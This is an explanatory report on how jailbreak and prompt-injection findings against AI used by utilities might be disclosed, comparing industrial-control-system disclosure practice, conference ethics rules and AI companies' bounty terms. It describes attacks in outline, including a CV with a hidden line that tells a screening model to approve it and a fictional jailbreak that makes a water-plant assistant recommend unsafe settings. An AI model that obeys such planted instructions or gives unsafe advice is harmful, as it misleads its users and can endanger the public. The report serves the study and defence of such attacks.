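# Disclosure norms for jailbreak research on AI in critical infrastructure

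## What jailbreaks mean for AI in critical infrastructure

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies that train AI models teach them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and often add filters. Security researchers look for ways past these safeguards, partly so that the companies can repair them. A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. Disclosure norms are the shared expectations that guide those decisions.

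Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot do without, such as power, water and transport. Researchers who find a flaw in the control equipment of a power station or water works usually report it privately to those who can fix it, then publish at an agreed time. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. No settled rule covers jailbreaks, and utilities are starting to use AI models in their offices and plants. Whether coordinated disclosure would suit jailbreaks of these models depends a good deal on what kind of AI the utilities run, where they use it and who can repair it.

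### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. People often confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", two attacks on these models that differ in who supplies the hostile text. In a jailbreak, the person using the model supplies it. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

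The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the primary user is often the victim. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate, who has never had access to the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. David C traces the problem to the design of language models, which handle instructions and data as one stream of text, and doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely.

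People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a blog post that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). NIST's categories also overlap, since an injected document can carry a jailbreak. The distinction is still useful to a utility because it determines who can attack. A jailbreak requires somebody at the keyboard, whether an employee, a contractor, or an intruder with a stolen login. A prompt injection may require only a supplier's manual or maintenance report that the model reads.

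Jailbreaks also vary in scope. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of forbidden requests. A transferable jailbreak works on models other than the one the researcher found it on, so a single finding can concern several companies.

### Control systems and their priorities

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers and software that run a physical process at a site such as a water works or an electrical substation. Operational technology (OT) is the wider term for all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, including building automation and transport systems as well as ICS.

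People who protect operational technology (OT) rank their goals differently from people who protect office computers. NIST's 2023 guide to OT security describes the usual order for information technology (IT) as confidentiality, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability (the system works when people need it). In a plant, safety comes first, followed by availability and integrity, with confidentiality last. A leaked spreadsheet can cost a company money, but a pump that stops or a valve that opens at the wrong moment can injure people or leave a town without water.

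This ranking makes repairs slow. An office can often update and restart its machines overnight, but a plant may not be able to tolerate even a reboot. Its engineers therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead, test each change thoroughly and introduce it in stages. NIST puts the typical life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15. A whole OT system can run for more than 20 years, sometimes long after its vendor has stopped supplying fixes. Operators of such equipment rely on compensating controls, which limit the harm a flaw can do without removing it. For example, a firewall can inspect all traffic to an old controller.

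The word "safety" causes confusion here. In operational technology (OT), it means freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. AI companies use it much more broadly, to cover anything harmful a model might say or do. If a chatbot helps a stranger plan a break-in at a pumping station, the AI company would call that a safety failure, even though the pumps may still be running safely by an engineer's definition.

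### Where utilities use AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the fullest official account of AI in critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States. It sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial organization's equipment into levels, from machinery at the bottom to business offices at the top.

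| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
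| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflow, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Most AI systems at levels 0 to 3 are predictive models. They take in measurements and return a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or the probability that a bearing will fail. Users don't give them requests in words, and they have no safeguards against forbidden requests, so there is nothing to jailbreak. An attacker could feed them false readings, but that is a different attack with different remedies.

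Language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, often working on data that the utility has exported from its plant. In its summary of the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) lists pushing data out of the OT environment to a separate AI system, where appropriate, as one of the main protections. The AI can then read plant data without a standing connection into the plant. In this arrangement, a jailbreak would mostly affect the utility's office systems.

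The trade press suggests that everyday uses of AI in critical infrastructure are modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand among the applications at electric utilities. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If that is right, many would also struggle to tell afterwards whether anyone had jailbroken the system.

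Some deployments go further and let AI control equipment directly, as South Korea's state water company, K-water, does. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes a system that controls all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone, and counts 43 plants in the program. Every one to five minutes, the software makes new predictions and uses them to set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. To dose the chemical that makes dirt clump together, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the right amount from measurements such as cloudiness and acidity, injects it, and corrects the dose as new readings arrive. Operators who did this by hand took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government document on K-water's Hwaseong plant describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal.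 However, the models that Shin lists are predictive, so jailbreaks don't apply to them even though they have a great deal of control over the water.

Emerson, an American maker of control systems, launched the Ovation Virtual Advisor in July 2025 as the first generative AI advisor inside an automation system for power and water (Emerson, 2025). The product uses a language model and only gives advice. According to *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, it draws on live operating conditions and system history to answer questions and guide staff through troubleshooting. It runs on an Emerson-supplied server on the customer's premises, and users remain responsible for checking its output. Customers can add their own procedures and documents. Emerson intends the platform to support "agentic" applications over time, which would take actions themselves.

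K-water is now adding a language model of its own to explain its autonomous system's decisions to operators in plain language, using manuals and diagnostic reports. MakinaRocks, a Korean AI company, announced the project in *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026). The model will run on servers without internet access in K-water's regional offices. MakinaRocks says the reason for the project is that operators had difficulty understanding the system's "recommendations", which limited their trust and the system's adoption. This account fits poorly with Shin's description of plants that dose themselves. Both accounts are promotional, and the degree of human control probably varies from plant to plant.

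Language models have begun to move from the business network towards the control room, although CISA and its partners hold that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. In the Emerson and MakinaRocks designs, the model gives information to a person who can change the settings. A jailbreak would do damage by making the model give that person bad advice that looks sound.

### Two different cases

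Discussions of jailbreaks and infrastructure often run together two situations:

- **Case (a):** someone jailbreaks an AI system that a utility uses, so that the system gives bad advice or takes a harmful action.
- **Case (b):** someone jailbreaks a general model, such as a public chatbot, and uses its help to attack a utility that may have no AI at all.

NIST lists attackers' goals that roughly match the two cases. Manipulating the tools an AI agent can use violates the system's integrity, as in case (a), and getting around a model's refusals to obtain harmful output is enabling misuse, as in case (b). CISA and its partners cover only case (a) in their guidance; they expressly exclude the misuse of AI and refer readers elsewhere.

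The disclosure question differs between the two cases. In case (a), the affected product has a name, a seller and known customers. A notice could tell them to switch a feature off or to check its advice against another source, much as a notice about a faulty controller would. How serious the finding is depends on what the product can reach and on who checks its output.

In case (b), the attacker, not the utility, runs the jailbroken model. The flaw is in the model developer's safeguards, which a utility cannot fix. It can only strengthen its general defenses, which it already had reason to do. Every utility is a possible target, so there is no obvious list of people to warn. The seriousness of the finding depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker could have done without it.

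### Developer, integrator and operator

Case (a) usually involves at least three parties. The developer trains the AI model and maintains its safeguards. The integrator builds the model into a product for industrial use. The operator, a utility or plant owner, runs the equipment. One company can fill two of these roles, and several companies can share one. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, from the Blue Dot Network, an international certification scheme for infrastructure, describes a consortium of small and medium-sized firms that worked on K-water's plant. The consortium's leader, BizData, worked with one group on the automated dosing and with another on energy management. A researcher who found a flaw in such a plant might have trouble working out which company was responsible for it.

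CISA and its partners advise operators to ask where a vendor hosts its models, whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and under what conditions the operator can disable the AI features, and to settle these terms by contract. They also want AI vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to reporting ordinary vulnerabilities. A jailbreak of an operations assistant seems to fit that description. However, the guidance is voluntary, and vendors can only tell customers about jailbreaks they know of.

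### A water-utility example

In a fictional example of the disclosure problem, an integrator sells water utilities an operations assistant built on a developer's language model. The assistant reads plant data and recommends settings such as chlorine doses and pump speeds, and the utility's staff decide whether to apply them. The assistant's safeguards are supposed to keep every recommendation within the plant's safe limits.

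The product comes in two versions. The hosted version sends each question over the internet to a model in the developer's data center. The on-site version runs on a server at the plant with no outside connection, using a frozen copy of the model that stays unchanged until someone replaces it. A researcher then finds a jailbreak that makes both versions recommend settings outside the safe limits.

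Nobody has come to harm yet. Whether anyone does depends on how the staff member who reads the recommendation responds and whether the underlying controller has its own hard limit. The parties differ in what they know and what they can do. The developer can change the hosted model for all customers at once, but not the frozen copies. The integrator knows which utilities bought the product and can prepare a new on-site version, which each utility must then test and install. The utilities could switch the assistant off the same afternoon if someone told them to. The researcher knows the integrator's name from the product but may not know whose model it uses.

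Suppose the researcher does identify the model, tries the same jailbreak on the developer's public chatbot, and finds that it works there too. The finding now also falls under case (b), and a report to the integrator alone would not reach the developer, whose chatbot anyone can use.

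## How flaws in industrial control systems are disclosed

If the researcher in the water-utility example had found an ordinary software flaw in a pump controller, they could have reported it through a well-used route, either to the controller's maker or to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to the affected companies and arranges publication. CISA is the main US coordinator for industrial equipment. It took over this role from the Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (ICS-CERT), a unit of the Department of Homeland Security. A team at the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, helps CISA handle cases.

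The written rules are short and leave a great deal to negotiation between the coordinator, the vendor and the researcher.

### One report through the five phases

In its coordination report for 2016, ICS-CERT divides the process into five phases: identification, vendor notification and validation, mitigation, disclosure, and finalization. Five flaws in ISaGRAF Runtime, software that runs the control program inside an industrial controller, went through much the same steps under CISA a few years later. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of control equipment, uses the software in several of its products, and other manufacturers build it into theirs. In its public notice, *Rockwell Automation ISaGRAF5 Runtime (Update A)* (2021), CISA scored the worst flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity and warned that an attacker might be able to run their own code on the equipment.

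In the identification phase, ICS-CERT learned of a flaw from a researcher, a vendor or public sources. Staff reviewed it and opened a ticket, the case file for that report. Kendall Bean, who leads the Idaho team, says in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) that analysts now also search old cases and the CVE list, a public catalog that gives each known flaw an identifier, to make sure the finding is new. The security company Kaspersky reported the ISaGRAF flaws directly to the vendor. It reported the worst one on February 21, 2020, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-20-022* (2021).

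Next, the coordinator asks the vendor to confirm that the flaw is real. Analysts prefer to do this through VINCE, an online platform where the researcher, vendor and coordinator can correspond. Vendors seldom dispute a report outright; in fiscal 2016 they refuted 10 of the 2,282 flaws reported to ICS-CERT. Rockwell confirmed the worst ISaGRAF flaw on March 11, 19 days after hearing of it. If a vendor doesn't cooperate, the Idaho laboratory has a testing group that can assess the flaw and check possible remedies.

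In the mitigation phase, the vendor develops a fix while the coordinator offers advice. Most of the bargaining over dates also happens in this phase. Bean describes the Idaho team as a mediator between the vendor's development cycle and the researcher's disclosure policy. Where possible, the researcher tests the fix before publication, since the vendor may not have the tools that exposed the flaw. If no patch is possible, the parties agree on compensating controls. Rockwell released a new version of ISaGRAF Runtime and also told customers to restrict network access to it. For one family of small controllers, its advice included setting a password and, on some models, leaving the mode switch in the "run" position.

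Once the researcher and vendor have reviewed a draft notice, CISA publishes it on its website and sends a record to the CVE list. CISA released the ISaGRAF notice on a restricted government portal on October 6, 2020, and on its public website on June 8, 2021, 473 days after Kaspersky's report. CISA says it aims for the coordinator, vendor and researcher to publish simultaneously, but Kaspersky published its own notice five weeks after CISA's public release.

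During finalization, staff add the last details to the ticket and close it, but the notice can still change. CISA later updated the ISaGRAF notice to add devices made by Xylem, a water-technology company, to a list that already included a GE control system. It also warned that other vendors might use the software.

That update shows a problem that also arises with jailbreaks, which is that users may not know a flaw affects them. ISaGRAF is built into other companies' products, much as a language model is built into an operations assistant. A utility with a Xylem device might have read the first version of the notice and seen no reason to act. Coordinators have handled such cases for years without a complete list of who uses the affected component.

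### Alerts and advisories

This process produces an advisory, which describes the flaw, names the affected products and usually gives the vendor's recommended fix or compensating controls. An alert covers a flaw or threat that is already public, for example because a researcher published without coordination. ICS-CERT typically released an alert, with basic protective steps, soon after the information or a working attack appeared, because waiting for the vendor would no longer keep the flaw secret. It released 17 alerts and 157 advisories in fiscal 2016.

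Jailbreak disclosure would distinguish between methods reported privately and methods already circulating online. An alert about a method already online could go out at once, though it might offer little beyond advice to switch a feature off.

CISA still publishes advisories at a steady rate. JVN (2026), a Japanese vulnerability database, lists five new ones and one update from November 12, 2026. Four of the new ones cover Siemens building, energy and network products, and the fifth covers Siemens industrial software. The advisories' role may have changed somewhat, however. ICS-CERT presented the advisory as the product of its own coordination, whereas CISA's *cybersecurity advisories* page defines it as a concise summary, focused mainly on mitigations that vendors have already published. Such an advisory can be useful to operators even if CISA took no part in the negotiations that preceded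 it.

### The patch window

A public advisory reaches attackers and operators on the same day, while a plant may need weeks to test and install the fix. ICS-CERT used a "patch window" to give operators a head start. If a vendor needed more time to talk to its customers about a fix, the parties agreed on a period when the advisory would appear only on the Homeland Security Information Network, a restricted portal, before its public release.

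HSIN is open to government bodies at every level and to private and international partners in homeland security. ICS-CERT (2017) said in its newsletter that users could choose to be notified of changes to a document library immediately or in a daily or weekly summary. This favored utilities that had an account and somebody to read the messages. A small water utility without either would probably have learned of a flaw from its vendor or from the public notice.

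The window could last for months:

- An advisory on building-automation software from Automated Logic went on the portal on May 30, 2017 and became public 93 days later. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes Six Advisories* (2017), the vendor had patches for two of the three affected products, and the advisory did not mention a remedy for the third.
- An advisory on gpsd, open-source software that handles data from GPS receivers, spent 100 days on the portal before its release on February 14, 2019, going by the dates that CERT@VDE (2019), a German coordinator for industrial automation, reproduced.
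- The ISaGRAF advisory spent 245 days there, longer than the 228 days between Kaspersky's report and the portal notice.

Most advisories skipped the portal stage. In fiscal 2016, ICS-CERT sent 17 advisories to the portal, compared with 157 released. It also sent five alerts there, which is odd because alerts cover something already public. ICS-CERT says all the portal releases were made because vendors needed more time with their customers.

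It is unclear whether CISA still uses the portal this way. The latest clear example is the ISaGRAF notice from 2021. CISA's current description of its process, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, says that CISA may work with vendors to give users time to "obtain, test, and apply" a remedy before publication. Bean's slides from May 2026 also allow for rollout time when the parties set a date. Neither source mentions a portal. CISA may have ended the practice, or it may still use the portal without advertising it, since outsiders normally learn of a restricted advisory only after its public release. If CISA no longer uses the portal, operators depend mainly on vendors for early warning, and vendors know their direct customers but not always the final users of a component.

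The window would be the most useful part of industrial practice for handling a jailbreak in the on-site version of the water assistant, because utilities could act on a private warning while the integrator prepared a new version. The government would need a channel to reach those utilities, and somebody would have to decide whom to include.

### Deadlines on paper

Before July 2012, ICS-CERT let vendors decide when to disclose flaws. It then gave itself the power to publish 45 days after first contacting a vendor that did not respond or would not agree to a reasonable timetable (Dale Peterson, *SCADA Vulnerabilities*, 2012). Peterson, a control-system security specialist who had criticized the earlier approach, welcomed the change. CISA has kept the 45-day rule almost word for word.

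Two other published deadlines are useful for comparison. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles many kinds of software flaws, sets one in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Dragos (2022), an industrial cybersecurity company, sets the other for flaws its own staff discover.

| Organization | Deadline | Start of the clock | What it does at the deadline | Reasons for a different date |
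|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 45 days | First attempt to contact the vendor | May publish without a patch if the vendor is unresponsive or refuses a reasonable timetable | Active attacks, very serious threats, changes to standards, time customers need to patch, and other factors |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Initial report | Publishes with or without a patch | Active attacks, very serious or trivial threats, changes to standards |
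| Dragos | 90 days | First notice to the vendor | Publishes with or without a vendor advisory | Rare cases in which a cooperative vendor faces extenuating circumstances and delay serves the industry |

CERT/CC and CISA apply their 45-day rules differently. CERT/CC publishes on day 45 by default, and a vendor that wants longer has to negotiate. CISA may disclose a flaw without an uncooperative vendor no earlier than day 45, so a vendor that responds and proposes a plausible schedule may never face the deadline. Peterson agreed with this flexibility. He saw little sense in forcing disclosure after 45 days if nobody was exploiting the flaw, it was hard to find and the vendor was working diligently.

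CERT/CC considers its 45-day disclosure deadline already tough for a large organization to meet. It argues that a shorter one would achieve little and that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. Without any deadline, however, people who find flaws often feel they must publish to force the vendor to act, so the limit is partly meant to keep researchers willing to wait. CERT/CC can shorten it when attacks have begun and lengthen it when the remedy requires a hard change, such as a new standard or a change to the core of an operating system. To apply the policy to jailbreaks, a researcher would have to decide whether retraining a model counts as a hard change.

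CERT/CC also makes exceptions to secrecy during the embargo. It may inform vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, outside experts, its sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk, provided that they can contribute to a solution and have a trusted relationship with CERT/CC.

Dragos allows more time overall, 90 days, but expects the vendor to acknowledge the report and confirm the flaw within 28. If the vendor fails to respond or cooperate, Dragos can publish before the 90 days are up. It describes the flaw's context, impact and remedies, but never releases exploit code or enough detail for someone to build an attack. It also shares some assessments only with selected customers. Operators can therefore learn that a product needs attention without being told how to attack it, although outsiders may find such a vague notice harder to check.

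Dragos reports flaws only to the original manufacturer and leaves that company to inform anyone who resells the product under another name, because Dragos says it cannot reasonably navigate the commercial relationships involved. Under a similar policy, the developer of the water assistant could be responsible for telling every integrator about a jailbreak.

### What the 2026 guidance asks of suppliers

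The deadlines above bind coordinators and researchers more than vendors. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the Japanese coordinator JPCERT/CC, and the national cybersecurity centers of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published guidance on what they want from vendors. The guidance, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), is for software manufacturers and online service providers. That audience is broad enough to include a company that hosts a language model, but the guidance doesn't discuss AI models or jailbreaks.

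The agencies first ask for a public disclosure policy that tells researchers what they may test, what they must not do and how to report a finding. The policy should be open to anyone, whatever their age or nationality, except people under certain government sanctions. It should also include a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. The agencies want the scope for testing to be as wide as possible because attackers ignore such limits, but they expect researchers to do no more than is needed to confirm a flaw.

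The agencies suggest acknowledging a report within a set period, such as two to three business days. They don't set a deadline for publication. They advise each supplier to choose its own time frame for fixing and disclosing flaws, which can be a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. The supplier and researcher can adjust the embargo to allow enough time to develop and test a fix without undue delay.

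The agencies are wary of long embargoes because attackers may discover the same flaw independently before the embargo ends, and because the more people take part, the more likely one of them is to leak it, perhaps by accident. The risk of a leak makes early warning to operators harder to justify as their number grows. A patch window for one specialized controller might involve a few dozen companies, while one for a widely used language model could involve thousands.

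Once a supplier has confirmed a flaw, the agencies ask it to look for others of the same class, share the fix with the researcher for testing, and release guidance on time, even outside its normal product schedule. The supplier should not assume that customers have already secured their systems as recommended. The public notice should be free to read without a login and cover the cause, the affected versions, the severity, the remedies and any known attacks.

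The agencies also tell suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes. In a silent fix, the vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Customers who don't know why the new version matters are less likely to install it. This would matter a good deal for the on-site version of the water assistant, but much less for the hosted one.

A supplier without the staff to do all this can rely on a coordinator such as CISA, which the agencies consider well placed to handle cases involving many companies. The guidance is voluntary, though the agencies note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the EU to have a disclosure policy. Utilities can also put some pressure on suppliers. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), a notice from the information-sharing body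 for American water utilities, suggests that members consider a vendor's disclosure record before they buy and ask how their control-system suppliers accept reports.

### Fixes, coverage and time

In fiscal 2016, vendors provided fixes for 363 of the 394 flaws ICS-CERT analyzed, or 92.1%. ICS-CERT excluded 1,878 other flaws confirmed that year, which came from just two tickets generated by automated scanning tools, so that they would not distort the results. Researchers had validated only 54 of the 363 fixes. The percentage counts fixes that vendors made available, whether or not plants installed them.

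Recent figures suggest that CISA's advisories cover a limited share of published flaws. The security company Forescout counted 508 advisories in 2025, compared with the 185 that ICS-CERT reported for 2016. Yet Forescout found a CISA advisory for only 22% of the flaws that vendors and other response teams published. Dragos has found that about a quarter of advisories come with no patch or mitigation. This figure is not directly comparable with ICS-CERT's 92.1%, because Dragos counted advisories, while ICS-CERT counted individual flaws in cases it had closed.

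The process has also been slow by the standard of the 45-day rule. Chemical Facility Security News reported that, in ICS-CERT's data for fiscal 2015, 27% of tickets were resolved within 50 days and 29% were still unresolved after 200. The blog inferred that ICS-CERT interpreted a "reasonable" timetable very generously, and noted that the agency's report that year did not discuss the 45-day policy.

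In fiscal 2016, the median ICS-CERT ticket took 94 days to close, the average was 128 and the longest took 680. One ticket closed later that calendar year had been open for 901 days. ICS-CERT changed its method between the two years and advised against close comparisons, so these numbers don't establish whether the process was speeding up. ICS-CERT opened 186 tickets in fiscal 2016 and closed 143, and the figures cover only closed tickets, so they leave out any difficult case that remained open. A ticket closes only after the notice is published, so these times slightly overstate the wait for a notice.

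Even with those reservations, most cases ran past 45 days. The policy allows CISA to wait for a vendor that cooperates, so these delays did not necessarily breach it. In practice, the deadline works as a threat against vendors that don't cooperate, while for the rest the disclosure date depends on how long the repair takes. ICS-CERT did not report how often it carried out the threat. Dragos's 90-day limit is closer to the time cases took, but half the tickets closed in fiscal 2016 lasted 94 days or more, so many of those would have exceeded that limit too.

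A fixed 45-day embargo for jailbreaks would therefore be stricter than what most control-system vendors have faced. To copy the industry's practice, AI developers and researchers would need a coordinator with the discretion to extend the embargo, and a way to tell whether a developer who asked for more time was making progress.

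## How jailbreak findings are published and reported today

Kaspersky reported the ISaGRAF flaws to Rockwell, and CISA then published them on its website. Jailbreaks have no equivalent process. Academic researchers usually publish what they find, within limits that conferences set. Others report their findings directly to the AI companies, on the companies' terms, or post them online.

### The academic habit

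University researchers who find a jailbreak typically post a paper about it as a preprint, which anyone can read before expert reviewers have checked it. They often also release code and test prompts so that others can repeat the experiment and try new defenses against the same attack. Some teams tell the affected developers shortly before the paper appears, and others don't mention telling anyone.

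In industrial practice, the parties negotiate the publication date around the vendor's repair, but the date of a jailbreak paper tends to depend on when the paper is finished and when the next conference deadline falls. A developer that hears about the paper a week ahead therefore has only that week to work on a fix before publication.

Conference review does little to delay publication. Two of the leading security conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), let authors post preprints during review. For the first round of its 2027 conference, USENIX Security took papers until August 25, 2026 and scheduled decisions for December 3. A team that posted its preprint on deadline day would have made its attack public 100 days before learning whether the reviewers had any ethical objection.

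### What conferences require

Conferences still have some influence because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. Conferences have different rules for notifying the people responsible for a system and for releasing attack material, which they treat as part of a paper's "artifacts" (the code, data and prompts behind its results).

USENIX has the most detailed rules on reporting flaws, in the ethics guidelines for its 2026 conference. It expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, because an attacker might find it independently and the responsible party may need time to respond. Authors who want to wait must argue convincingly that the delay benefits users or the public, and reviewers may reject a paper if its authors neither reported the flaw nor justified the delay. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened as a result. For a widespread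 flaw, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA. USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks that papers on machine-learning security may study, so the guidelines appear to cover jailbreak research.

For its 2027 conference, IEEE S&P strongly recommends that authors notify vendors before submitting a paper. It requires them to do so by the rebuttal deadline, the last date for answering reviewers' questions, and allows more time only in exceptional situations. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, covers disclosure in a single sentence of its code of ethics: authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

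| Conference | Notice | Release of attack material |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | On discovery, unless the authors justify a delay | Expected at submission; authors may withhold material that attackers could use before defenses are in place, if they explain why |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Preferably before submission, and by the rebuttal deadline at the latest | Strongly encouraged; authors of new attacks should discuss how others could misuse them |
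| NeurIPS 2026 | According to the system owner's procedure | Enough information to reproduce the results, which can be a description instead of code |

These rules call for notice, but none sets an embargo. A team could email a developer on Monday, post its preprint on Tuesday and still meet the IEEE S&P deadline. At authors' request, USENIX will hold an accepted paper until the first day of the conference, which would mean a wait of almost seven months for papers from the first round of 2027. However, this delay is not formally tied to whether anyone has fixed the flaw.

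Conferences generally favor open science, but they are flexible about attack material. For 2027, USENIX expects authors to make artifacts public when it accepts a paper, but it allows "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold them. It asks authors who do so to show the material to reviewers in confidence if they can. Reviewers can then check that an attack works without it being made public. This arrangement could work well for a jailbreak of a utility's assistant.

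The rules also change often. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 conference paper, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 people in the field. They found the conferences still had different ethics requirements, and interviewees complained that policies shifted from year to year. When USENIX made an ethics section compulsory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2027, USENIX has made the section optional again, though it strongly encourages one and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The requirements have also converged somewhat. ACM CCS, another of the four, refers authors to the USENIX 2026 ethics policy in its 2026 paper template.

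These rules apply only to people who submit papers, and they barely address the operators of affected equipment. IEEE S&P mentions "other stakeholders" besides vendors, and USENIX tells authors to consider everyone their work might affect, but neither tells researchers to warn utilities.

### What AI vendors accept

The NeurIPS rule works only if the system's owner has a disclosure procedure, and many AI companies don't have one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched bug-bounty platforms, the web and each company's site for a reporting channel.

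Researchers found no channel for security reports, not even an email address, at 96 of the companies, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but they expected an outside researcher to have just as much difficulty finding them. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a disclosure policy without payment. The remaining companies with a channel gave only a contact address.

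Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that provide AI models did better, with about half mentioning them. Among the policies that dealt with particular kinds of flaw, jailbreaks fared badly:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
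| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept a report when it described a kind of damage that security teams already recognized, such as one customer reading another's data. Of the vendors that explained why they excluded AI flaws in general, eight wanted more evidence of security impact, seven regarded the behavior as expected, and five objected that researchers could not reproduce it reliably.

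The jailbreak figures come from only 11 policies, so they reflect the companies that have taken a position more than the industry as a whole. The largest group, 115 companies, had a reporting channel but no stated position on AI flaws. Some of these companies use a bounty platform whose submission form now includes a category for language-model flaws. A researcher can file a jailbreak there without knowing whether the company will treat it as valid.

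Policies that mention AI tend to be better in other respects. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of them offer a safe harbor, compared with 18% of other policies, and 65% state a response time, compared with 31%. Safe harbor is particularly important for jailbreaks because testing a model for forbidden output usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Without that protection, a researcher who admits to the test risks losing their account and possibly being sued.

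The study has limited relevance to critical infrastructure. It covered companies whose main products involve a good deal of AI, and Piao and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to smaller vendors that add an off-the-shelf model to another product. Their preliminary look at such vendors suggested that these companies had not yet adopted policies on AI flaws. The integrator in the water-utility example could easily be one of them, with a well-run process for handling faulty controllers but none for jailbreaks. The team also recognizes that it can be hard to find out whose model a product uses, as in that example.

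### Reporting routes in 2026

Company policies change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) gives a more recent account of the largest developers' policies. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Both argue for reform in the article, but they quote the companies' terms at some length.

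| Company | Route for jailbreaks | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers need the company's acceptance and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic | Bounty covering the same weapons | Same requirements; secrecy continues after a fix |
| Anthropic | Open program for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 | No NDA and no payment; the researcher coordinates the publication date with Anthropic |
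| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal-complaint form in its products | Its vulnerability program excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its vulnerability program excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Its bounty excludes "model issues" |

The weapons bounties have broad secrecy terms. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without its express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these terms leave it unclear whether someone who finds a transferable jailbreak may report it to another developer whose model has the same weakness. They also read the agreements as preventing disclosure to governments.

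For infrastructure, terms like these would rule out a patch window, because a researcher who had signed them could not tell an integrator or a utility about the finding without the developer's consent. The bounties also depart from the July 2026 advice of CISA and its partners on NDAs for ordinary flaws. The developers have reasons for secrecy, particularly where weapons are concerned, but unlike an embargo, the restrictions have no end date.

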